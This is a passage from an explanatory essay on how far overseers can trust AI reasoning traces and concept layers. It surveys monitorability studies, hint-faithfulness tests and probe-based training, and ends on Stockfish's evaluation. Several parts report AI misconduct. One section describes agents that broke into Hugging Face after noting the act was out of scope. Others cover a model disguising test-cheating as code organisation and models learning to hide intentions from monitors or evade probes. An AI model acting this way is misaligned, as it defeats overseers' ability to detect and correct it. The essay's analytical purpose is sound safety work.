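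*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) proposes using this text for oversight, with automated monitors that read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. Its more than 40 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper gives two reasons to expect the text to be informative. On hard tasks, a model may need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. On easier tasks, it may still write out its reasons, but only from a tendency that could fade. The case for relying on the text therefore depends on how much dangerous behaviour involves hard tasks.

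### What has to pass through the text

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which compute in a stack of layers. Each token's state goes up through the stack once. At every layer, the model can draw on what it computed for earlier tokens at the layer below. Information can therefore move up the stack and on to later tokens, but never back down. To return a result from the top of the stack to the bottom, the model has to write it as a token, which it then reads as new input.

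Suppose a model has four layers that can each do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes ten steps that each depend on the one before. The model does the first four steps in one pass through its layers, writes down the result, does steps five to eight on the next pass, writes again, and finishes on the third. The results of steps four and eight have to appear in the text in some form. If the problem took three steps, the model could answer in one pass, and anything it wrote beforehand would be optional.

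Real models have many more layers, and nobody can count the steps in a decision so precisely, but depth still limits how many dependent steps a model can do in one pass. Chain of thought is therefore a partial bottleneck, because longer sequences of dependent steps must go through it, while any computation that fits into one pass can bypass it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of a model bypassing its written reasoning. The researchers asked Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told it to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. Recalling a nickname doesn't take a long chain of steps, so the text had nothing to do with the answer.

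Korbak and colleagues argue that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this central claim the externalized reasoning property. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the readability is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text and mostly still use words in their usual senses.

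The property also doesn't guarantee that the text contains the part of the reasoning an overseer cares about. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could write down harmless working for a hard task while doing the incriminating reasoning within a single forward pass. They think that sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would probably take enough planning to show up in the text. But they leave open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes decisions.

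### Seventeen bits against 65,536

A token of written reasoning can carry far less information than the model's internal state can hold. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits, as much as almost 4,000 tokens.

| Channel | Most it could carry |
|---|---|
| Ten hard yes-or-no concepts | 10 bits |
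| One written token | about 17 bits |
| Which 32 of Steerling-8B's 33,732 known concepts are active | about 364 bits |
| 1,000 written tokens | about 16,600 bits |
| One hidden state | 65,536 bits |

Writing a token resembles rounding a soft concept to a hard one. The model scores every word in its vocabulary, but only the chosen word is fed back into the first layer, so each new round of computation starts from a small, visible addition to the text. If "approve" narrowly beat "refuse", the word "approve" does not show how close the scores were.

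These figures are upper limits, and ordinary prose carries much less information because it is predictable. They also apply only to the path from the model's last layer back to its first. When processing later tokens, the model can still use the full internal states of earlier ones, moving up one layer at a time. This second path bypasses the written text and can carry a lot of information, but only through a limited number of steps.

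A long chain of thought still has plenty of room for leakage, which here would mean words carrying information other than their ordinary meaning. A chain of 10,000 tokens can carry at most about 166,000 bits, far more than a model would need for a private code. Korbak and colleagues consider such leakage possible but think that training on human language works against it. OpenAI's tests found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task needs inside unrelated text.

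### Sentences in place of slots

Unlike Steerling-8B's library of known concepts, written reasoning has an open vocabulary. A reasoning model can write "the run failed and the log shows it" even if nobody put that idea on a list. It can also arrange ideas in order and join them with "because" or "but". Written reasoning is therefore much closer than any list of active concepts to the record of beliefs, goals and reasons that Chalmers wants.

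Unlike a chain of thought, the loan model had fixed slots, so an auditor could compare a million applications by reading down the column for missed payments. A zero there meant that missed payments contributed nothing. If a chain of thought doesn't mention missed payments, they may have had no effect, or the model may have used them without writing about them.

Written reasoning also lacks an exact link to the output. In the loan model, missed payments contributed −2.4 to the score, and anyone could check the sum. No formula gives a sentence's contribution to an answer, so researchers must estimate it by experiment. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one method, which is to rerun a model from different points in its reasoning and see how the distribution of final answers changes. If the answers shift sharply after one sentence, that sentence probably influenced the answer.

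Researchers can also insert text into a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the inserted text told the model to leave out something one would expect in the answer. One fragment told the model to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and another gave a hatred of humans as the reason. The insertions influenced the answers, which shows that written reasoning can affect a model's output, but the models didn't disclose that influence. Reading the reasoning may therefore give a better explanation of why a model left out Einstein than asking the model.

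### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is right. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Thought Branches* cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) for the finding that hints can change a model's answers even when its chain of thought never mentions the hints.

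Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints pointed to wrong answers, which made it easier to tell when a model had followed one. Models followed the hint in 10,506 cases, and in 11.8% of these neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Access to the reasoning helped a great deal, because someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the 10,506 cases.

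Where the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a professor's opinion in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. For hints that Young classes as unethical, they did so only in the reasoning 62.7% of the time. The share of cases in which the reasoning and the answer diverged also varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

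These rates depend heavily on how faithfulness is judged. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one language model classified 69.7% of cases as faithful, while a pipeline that combined text matching with other models classified 82.6% as faithful. For hints based on someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A passing mention of a hint can count as an acknowledgement under one rule but not another, and even a clear mention doesn't show how much the hint influenced the decision.

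Following a hint also takes very little computation. Korbak and colleagues observe that tests of this kind usually involve simple questions and do not distinguish what a model must write from what it tends to write. The results are therefore weak evidence about long plans, where a model has to do more of its reasoning in the text. They are more worrying for quick decisions. If a loan model with written reasoning used an applicant's district as these models used their hints, an officer could read a sensible argument about income and debt and never learn that the district had changed the decision.

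### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a more direct measure of monitorability. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads some part of the record and answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI introduced the suite with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the monitor has to detect whether a hint changed the answer. In others it has to identify the steps of a solution, or tell whether a program cheats on its tests. The score is the product of two rates:

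g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores zero because it never clears anything. OpenAI found that monitors did far better with access to the reasoning than with outputs alone, and generally better when the reasoning was longer.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most lengths of reasoning. According to OpenAI, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought that omitted or weakened the evidence, including some that were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when the researchers compared longer chains of similar length. Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions and outputs, in a few cases because its final answers cited the hint more often. But monitors that saw everything still generally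 did worse with Astra.

In two of the environments, Astra's reasoning was less informative even when it was long. In one, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions, which shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of the opinion. In the other, a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe cheating workarounds as ordinary code organisation, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the euphemism misleads a reader much as a concept with a misleading name would.

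The health example also shows a limit of simpler measures. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These ratings are practical to repeat throughout development and would show if the reasoning was turning into gibberish or very short notes. However, a clear and complete argument could score well on both measures even if the patient's opinion had determined the answer.

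The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without writing anything first. It estimated that Sol's success rate fell to half on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra's fell to half on problems that take 30.9 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the increase may be due to Astra having seen the problems in training. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could.

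This result seems more important than the drop in the monitorability scores. A developer may be able to train a model to write more, but a model that can solve harder problems in one pass needs written reasoning less. As the model improves, more of its reasoning bypasses the text, even if what it writes stays honest.

Astra's text has also become somewhat harder to read and easier for the model to control. The institute found Astra's style more compressed than earlier models', with more unclear phrases, although people can generally still follow it. Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. A finding that reasoning models struggle to do this had earlier reassured OpenAI. This control matters because text that a model can easily shape is weaker evidence of how it reached a decision.

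Outside readers may get summaries instead of the raw reasoning. In the institute's tests, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in monitorability among the most important facts about Astra's release. It also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that its behaviour better matches what its developers intend. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. Some of that difference could arise because the monitor is worse at detecting misbehaviour by Astra. To explain all of it, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at detecting Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting someone's data, but is harder to rule out for subtle ones.

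### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Someone who saw only their actions might well have concluded that they were looking for the answers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion by reading the agents' reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought. They used AI systems to tag every motive expressed in the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour.

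| Motive in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The table alone doesn't show which of the first two motives mattered more, because they overlap so much. When METR had the AI systems choose a primary motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart.

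The reasoning also revealed a mistaken belief that helps explain the attack. The agents had already worked out how to generate the codes that served as proof of success. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check.

One agent noted that the attack was outside its permitted scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It stated a judgement about the rules, two reasons for breaking them and an intention to continue. A concept layer might have shown the concepts "hacking", "permission" and "teamwork", which would also fit an agent that had decided to stop.

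The case also shows how much readers now depend on other models. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they had no time to check the motive tags closely. Even where they quote or paraphrase the reasoning themselves, they mark some phrases as unclear.

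The investigation is still good evidence that people can learn things from a chain of thought that they would not learn from the agents' actions. It is weaker evidence for the exact numbers. It also doesn't show that the stated motives caused the attack, since nobody reran the agents with the sentences stating those motives removed.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model could keep the benefits of long reasoning without writing it down. In latent reasoning, the model passes vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words from one round of computation to the next. For example, it can feed its final hidden state directly back in as the next input.

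Another is the looped Transformer, also called recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) describes this design, in which the model sends its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. With the four-layer model and the ten-step problem, three trips through the layers would allow twelve steps, so the model could finish the problem and write only the answer. Each trip would carry up to 65,536 bits, compared with 17 for a token, and no reader would know what those bits meant.

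This would remove the readable layer by removing the need for it. A looped model might still write out some of its reasoning, from habit or because its developer rewards it. But a reader could no longer infer that solving a hard problem must have left traces in the text.

According to Kahn, studies have found that looped Transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Kahn doesn't name the studies, and savings in research models may not carry over to a frontier system. Written reasoning now comes as a by-product of making models more capable, but if even the 50% saving held, keeping it would take twice the computing power, which would give developers a reason to drop it. They also have a reason to hide it, because competitors can train cheaper models on reasoning they can read.

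Astra reportedly uses the technique in part of its architecture. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, said that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details later. OpenAI writes in the system card that it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's improvement at controlling its reasoning. Those changes could still have contributed to the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes on problems solved without writing. Extra loops should raise that number, but so should better training or contamination, and only a comparison with an unlooped version of the model could separate these effects.

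Several critics Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry standard on monitorability. Korbak and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that a developer considering an architecture without monitorable reasoning should document its decision on whether to go ahead. They also raised the possibility of hybrid designs that keep part of the reasoning visible, which is roughly what OpenAI says it has built.

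### How far to rely on it

Written reasoning has already been useful in frontier systems, where concept layers have not yet been applied. It helped investigators explain a real attack, and monitors detect more when they can read it. Researchers have no equally developed substitute for it in frontier agents, and OpenAI says it is still investigating how to read internal activations. Giving up written reasoning before another method is ready would be a mistake, even for someone who expects it to stop working.

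*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year chain of thought very probably won't be able to do the job developers now give it. There is real evidence of a decline, but the one-year timeline is based on very few models. Korbak and colleagues list several ways the text could become less informative, including heavier reinforcement learning and training on the content of the reasoning, which could teach a model to write what its developers like to read. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring degrade further than a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned.

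A model's written reasoning is much more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. A reviewer has good reason to step in if an agent writes that it will delete a log to hide a failed run. But if the agent writes only about disk space, the reviewer learns little, because the model could make such a simple decision in a single forward pass, without writing down its real reason.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out requirements for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. These include two things developers would have to show: that causing a catastrophe takes more reasoning than the model can do unseen, through single passes alone, and that the model's reasoning remains monitorable.

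The institute's mathematics result gives a rough sense of the margin. Suppose an act of sabotage takes as much reasoning as a problem that would occupy a person for eight hours. With a limit of 30.9 minutes, Astra would still have to write down much of that reasoning. Another increase of the same proportion would raise the limit to about four and a half hours, and one more would raise it to about 38. These figures are not a forecast, because competition mathematics is a poor stand-in for sabotage and two models are too few to establish a trend. A developer who relies on written reasoning would need to repeat the measurement for every new model, using tasks much closer to the harm in question.

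## Whether named concepts stay truthful under optimization pressure

A concept layer that passes every check can still become misleading if the developer continues training the model. Training keeps any change that lowers the loss or raises the reward, including changes that make a variable match its named concept less closely.

This pressure has three sources. The first is the task loss. If it flows through the concepts, training adjusts their values to improve the answers, whether or not the values still fit the names. The second is a reward for how the readable layer looks. The third is a developer training several models and keeping the one that reads best. For the lender, these would mean training g on defaults, rewarding g for every file that shows no missed payments, and choosing between models by how sensible their explanations sound.

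### The price of moving a concept from 0.9 to 0.8

In joint training, λ is the weight on the concept loss. When a concept's true label is 1, its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Moving p from 0.9 to 0.8 raises that loss from 0.105 to 0.223 nats, a cost of 0.118. The distortion therefore lowers the total loss whenever

task gain > 0.118 × λ

| Task gain from the distortion (nats) | Change in total loss, λ = 1 | Change in total loss, λ = 0.1 |
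|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | +0.113 | +0.007 |
| 0.05 | +0.068 | −0.038 |
| 0.2 | −0.082 | −0.188 |

In the middle row, training would favor the distortion at a weight of 0.1 but not at a weight of 1. At a weight of 1, the distortion would have to raise the probability of the correct answer by an eighth for training to favor it. The required rise falls to 1.2% at a weight of 0.1 and to 0.12% at 0.01, the weight at which Havasi and colleagues' joint bird model almost never got all its concepts right.

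A larger weight on the concept loss penalizes distortion more but can't rule it out, because the smallest distortions barely raise that loss. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a group of inputs, and the concept is present in nine out of ten of them. Lowering the value to 0.89 raises the loss by 0.011 nats on each of the nine and reduces it by 0.095 on the tenth, so the average rises by about 0.0005. Lowering it to 0.8 raises the average by 0.037, 70 times as much for a shift only ten times as large. The benefit to the task, if there is one, usually grows in proportion to the shift while the shift is small. Some distortion will then reduce the total loss at any finite weight, and a code with 100 readable levels needs steps of only 0.01.

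Steerling-8B's concept loss has a weight of 1 but only slightly penalizes distorting a single concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines that loss as an average over all 33,732 known concepts, so moving one of them from 0.9 to 0.8 adds only 0.118 / 33,732, or about 3.5 millionths of a nat, to the loss. The language modelling loss is an average over blanked tokens. In a chunk with 75 blanks, the distortion would lower the total loss if it improved the prediction of a single token by 0.0003 nats.

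The weight gives any one concept very little protection, so most of the protection has to come from elsewhere. Teacher forcing stops the task loss from changing the known concepts on every step where labelled values replace the model's own. The residual also helps because it makes up for any change in the concept values, so those values affect a prediction only where dropout blanks the residual.

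If the code follows the published equations, the share of the task signal that reaches the known concepts is very roughly the dropout rate times the share of steps without labels. This share was 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, at the end of the main run, and 0.3 × 1, or 30%, by the end of mid-training. Raising the dropout rate made the model depend more on its concepts but also exposed them to more of the pressure that can distort them.

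### Names and overlap in Steerling-8B's training log

The researchers tested the effect of teacher forcing on two models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The share of steps with labelled values fell from 100% to 50% in the first model and to zero in the second. They then rated how well the words each concept favours match its name. The rating rose to about 3.7 out of 5 in the first model but stalled near 2.6 in the second. Validation loss and the two capability tests showed no difference between the models. This is the project's clearest evidence that concepts in a language model can fail to match their names, and a developer who measured only capability would have missed it.

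Concept names seem to hold up better once they have formed. In the small models of the scaling sweeps, the researchers removed the labelled values only in the last fifth of training, as the learning rate fell to zero, and the rating barely moved. Steerling-8B's rating rose slightly in mid-training, from 3.73 to 3.77, as the labelled values disappeared. But mid-training also rewarded the model for choosing words typical of a concept during steering, which is close to what the rating measures, so the rise is less reassuring than it looks.

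During the main run, the concepts' share of the prediction rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The match between words and names peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then fell, and the concept loss dropped early and then rose. Both of these later changes are small, but they go in the direction one would expect if the task loss were shifting the concepts away from what their names mean.

The overlap between known and unknown concepts changed much more. It stayed low for the first two-thirds of the run, rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7, and ended at 1.907. When concepts overlap, setting "tenancy law" to zero, for example, removes only some of the information about tenancy law, because the unnamed part also contains some, but the overlap doesn't make the name false.

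The researchers blame two schedules that made training harder at the same time. Late in the run, most of each training text was blanks. The output layer was also receiving more of the model's own concept values and fewer supplied ones (labelled values for the known part and an ideal remainder for the unknown part). They argue that, with less guidance, both parts came to encode overlapping information.

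The researchers inferred this explanation by comparing the training schedules with the log, without an experiment to separate the causes, and the timing fits only partly. Teacher forcing for the known concepts reached its minimum halfway through the run, well before overlap rose. The proportion of blanks and the teacher forcing for the unknown part kept changing until the end, so they are more likely causes. In the small models, overlap fell to between a third and a tenth of its earlier level when they switched entirely to their own predictions at the end of training. The researchers also limited the number of active concepts at that stage, which may explain the fall. Even so, a model's reliance on its own predictions can't be enough to entangle its concepts.

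Mid-training repaired some of the damage. The researchers had noticed that their penalty on overlap would stop constraining the residual once the unknown part always supplied its own prediction, so they split it into two terms, one to keep the unknown part independent of the known concepts and one to keep the residual independent of them. With this and the other changes to the recipe, the overlap fell 19%, from 1.907 to 1.546, still far above its level for most of the main run. Instruction tuning then raised the overlap above its level before mid-training, although both penalties still applied. The researchers say the cause is unclear, but suggest that a question and its answer may differ more in their concepts than neighbouring passages of ordinary text do.

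The small test models showed no warning signs, so a developer training a larger model this way would have to monitor the concept measures throughout the run, and preferably also leakage scores like those of Parisini and colleagues.

### Rewarding the look of written reasoning

Written reasoning has no labels to keep it accurate, so a reward for how it looks can change it directly. Experiments on penalising written reasoning have found that a model can learn to leave its bad intentions out of the text while continuing the bad behaviour. OpenAI says, as of September 2026, that the automated graders scoring its models during reinforcement learning do not see the chain of thought.

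Developers can break that rule by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines a case in which OpenAI's graders read the reasoning and affected the reward during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake did not damage monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. So a limited amount of accidental grading need not make the reasoning harder to monitor. But OpenAI had to discover the accident and then work out its effects, and a company that never checked would have kept trusting its monitors.

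Hiding the reasoning from graders may not entirely remove the pressure on it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so habits that graders reward in the answer could spread to the reasoning.

### Probes used as rewards

A developer can also reward a model for its internal activity. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the most prominent advocate of using interpretability tools during training, but its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes how this fails. When a developer trains a probe to detect an unwanted behaviour and then adjusts the model to lower the probe's reading, the model in naive versions learns to evade the probe and keeps the behaviour. A similar problem arises when a developer tries to edit what a model learns. If the training data is mathematics written in pirate-speak and the developer deletes the "pirate" direction from each update, the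 model still learns pirate-speak by representing it another way.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a more successful version. They used probes to identify claims a model had probably made up and based a reinforcement learning reward on their readings, so that the model learned to correct claims it was unsure of. According to Goodfire, the method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* adds that the probe still worked as a monitor on the trained model, which Goodfire calls surprising.

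Much of the success probably came from placing the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, which read the text that the model in training wrote. The model in training could earn a higher reward only by writing different text, because changes to its internal activity that left the text the same had no effect on the probe. Text can fool a probe too, but it gives a model far less room to do so than thousands of freely adjustable internal numbers would.

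A student project at Stanford had a worse outcome. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Before this training, a linear probe on the model's internal activity could tell right solutions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.912. After 100 steps of training with rewards only for correct results, the AUC was 0.982. When the students included the probe's reading in the reward, performance collapsed.

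In that experiment, training the model on results preserved the information about correctness and made it easier to read. Training on the probe's output made the probe useless as a target, even though it had been a nearly perfect detector. Its AUC of 0.982 was measured on solutions the model was already producing, and reinforcement learning moves the model towards solutions on which nobody has tested the probe.

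The positive result is the stronger demonstration at useful scale, but it comes from the company that promotes the method and covers only one behaviour. That behaviour, making things up, is also a milder case than cheating on tests, which may earn an agent a higher task reward. In that case, a probe that penalised cheating would conflict with the rest of the training.

### The objection to Steerling-8B's labels

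Some people in AI safety call using interpretability tools in training "the most forbidden technique", because a model trained on a tool's readings may learn merely to produce the desired readings. The forum post about Guide Labs' release calls Steerling-8B an obvious example. Readers inspect the model through its concept layer, and training directly aligns that layer's activations with labels.

The best reply is that the model can influence a monitor's verdict but not a concept label. An annotator marks which concepts occur in the training text before the model sees it. If the label for "fraud" is 1, an activation of 0.9 adds 0.105 nats to the loss and an activation of 0.1 adds 2.3, before averaging over the library, so hiding the concept greatly increases the loss. If a developer instead rewards the model whenever a monitor reports no fraud, hiding fraud earns the same reward as being honest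 and may be easier to learn.

This reply refutes the comparison with penalised reasoning, at least for the training Steerling-8B has had so far. The poster's other worry, that the listed concepts may have no effect on the model's decisions, needs a different answer, because a layer can match every label and still contribute nothing. Residual dropout is meant to prevent that, and it seems to have mostly worked, since the model's benchmark results hold steady when the residual is removed.

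Part of the objection about evidence still holds. Once a developer has trained on a measure, a good score on it is mainly evidence that the training succeeded. Three of Steerling-8B's four interpretability measures correspond to things its losses reward. The fourth, the match between words and names, was independent in the main run but less so after the steering phases. As a general remedy, Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools have to use little compute, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. For Steerling-8B, this could mean building probes for "tenancy law" in the 32 ordinary layers and comparing them with the named concept. Goodfire concedes that the separation has limits, because the most successful tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information and could miss the same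 problems.

A more serious problem, which the forum post doesn't raise, is that the labels describe the model's text rather than its hidden state. Imagine that the coding agent writes "clearing old logs to free disk space" while its hidden state represents a plan to conceal a failed run. An annotator who sees only that sentence marks "concealment" as absent. If the concept layer activates "concealment" at 0.9, the concept loss penalizes it by 2.3 nats, even though the activation is correct. Supervised labels would therefore train the layer to agree with an outside reader of the text, and an overseer would learn nothing from it beyond what the text shows. Steerling-8B learned by imitating existing text, so it had no plan of its own for the labels to miss. The problem would begin with a model that acts for rewards.

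The wider argument about the technique is less polarised than its nickname suggests. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the case against applying it to language models in the straightforward way. Its defence is based on the human brain, whose reward system seems to respond to beliefs. People feel something when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, even though they can't see it. A safer design might also let reward respond to beliefs but prevent it from changing them, which the frozen copy does crudely. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* calls the subject a normal area of safety research. Its author doesn't know whether using such methods on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. That seems right for small models, where a failure would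 do little harm. The Countdown result is a good reason to wait before trying the technique on a model that people rely on.

### Choosing the model that reads best

Selection applies less optimization pressure than training because it conveys so little information. Before the main run, Steerling-8B's researchers compared two options for each of seven design choices, using three measures of capability and two of readability. Those seven choices conveyed at most 7 bits, whereas the main run made about 230,000 updates to the model's 8 billion parameters. The readability measures decided only one of the seven choices, the floor for teacher forcing. The researchers also kept the residual, although removing it would have produced a perfect score for concept contribution.

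Frontier developers can now use monitorability scores to choose between models. OpenAI has added results from its monitorability tests to the system cards of earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and has released much of the test material so that other developers can report their own results. Comparing models this way is useful, and it gives developers an incentive to release the model that scores best.

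Suppose that of 100 possible training runs, 88 produce an agent that behaves well, 10 produce one that misbehaves and writes about it, and 2 produce one that misbehaves without writing about it. If a developer discards every run that a monitor flags, 90 remain, of which 2 are bad. The risk falls from 12% to 2.2%, but the monitor can't detect the bad agents that remain. Now suppose the developer instead trains the 10 flagged agents until the monitor stops flagging them, and half learn to behave well while the other half learn to misbehave without writing about it. Seven of the 100 agents then misbehave undetected. With these invented numbers, discarding models is much safer than training away the warnings, but far more expensive when each run produces a frontier model.

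### Reinforcement learning through a concept layer

Nobody appears to have published a large reinforcement learning run on a model with a concept layer. Steerling-8B's training stopped before reinforcement learning, and its instruction tuning used an annotator's labels for each answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new text, which has no labels unless somebody supplies them.

Supplying the concept labels would take little compute, because the Atlas annotator is less than a tenth of Steerling-8B's size. The developer would need to keep the concept loss out of the reward, or the model could increase its reward by writing text that is easy to label. Even then, the labels would describe only what appears in the text.

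Freezing the concept layer would not be enough, because the 32 layers beneath it would keep changing, and they determine the frozen detectors' input. A developer could follow Prasad and colleagues more closely by freezing a copy of the entire model before reinforcement learning and running the new model's output through it. The copy's concepts would stay as accurate as they were, but they would describe how the old model processes the text. Their contributions would no longer add up to the new model's decisions, so the developer would lose the main benefit of building the layer in.

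The Countdown experiment gives some reason to expect that training on results alone will leave useful information readable. It doesn't show that a variable named in advance will keep its meaning, which is a harder requirement. Its puzzles also gave the model no advantage for hiding anything. A fair test would be to train a model of one or two billion parameters, with the concept layer in place, on coding tasks where cheating is sometimes rewarded. At intervals, people who knew which runs involved cheating could check whether the relevant concepts still activated.

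## Stockfish and the bitter lesson about hand-specified concepts

Optimization pressure can distort a named concept, but a developer may also delete the concept because something else works better. For years Stockfish, a free chess program, judged positions using terms that any club player would recognise. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network for the same job, and three years later they deleted the readable terms because the network worked better.

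A chess engine has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search tries moves, replies to those moves, and replies to the replies. The evaluation scores the position at the end of each sequence without looking further ahead. The engine then picks the move that leads to the best score it can force.

### One position in twelve terms

The old evaluation had much the same form as f in the loan model. *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (2020) describes it as a linear combination of factors, including material (what the pieces are worth), mobility (how many moves they have), king safety, and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. The code that the University of Vermont reproduces calculates most terms for White, subtracts the same terms for Black, and adds up the differences. Some terms were complex themselves. *Giraffe* (2015) divides the evaluation into nine parts and notes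 that material alone used polynomial regression to capture how pieces work together. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) lists 93 concepts from the public interface of Stockfish 8.

Users could print the terms for any position. Robert Pope posted a printout from Stockfish 6 in the chess programming forum thread *uci eval command*. In the position, White has only a king, in the corner, while Black has a king, a bishop and a pawn two squares from promotion. Scores are in pawns, and negative numbers favour Black. The engine calculated every term with both middlegame and endgame values, then blended the two totals according to how far the game had advanced.

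| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −2.95 | −4.83 |
| Imbalance between piece types | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Pawns | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Mobility | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| King safety | −0.71 | +0.19 |
| Passed pawns | −0.84 | −0.49 |
| Space | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Five other terms | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | −4.62 | −5.27 |
| Score the engine used | +0.07 | +0.07 |

The position is a draw, though anyone reading the terms would conclude that White is about five pawns behind and losing. The bishop moves only on dark squares and the pawn promotes on a light one, so Black can't drive the white king out of the corner. Stockfish had a special rule for this ending that overrode the sum of the terms. Another forum member, lucasart, explained this to Pope and suggested that the program print a note whenever endgame knowledge decides the score.

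Even this evaluation had a bypass, but it was fairly harmless because a person had written the special rule too, and anyone could look it up. Printing one more line would have corrected the explanation. The residual in Steerling-8B is harder to deal with because it has no written rule to print.

The printout also explains only the score of a single position, while the engine chooses a move by comparing scores from a huge number of positions. The Stockfish 18 release notes give a speed of over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. At twelve terms per position, one second of search would produce six billion entries. The readable terms didn't make the engine play like a human either. In a later forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, the user syzygy was surprised that anyone had thought it did, and called its play "typical computer play".

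### Adding the network and deleting the terms

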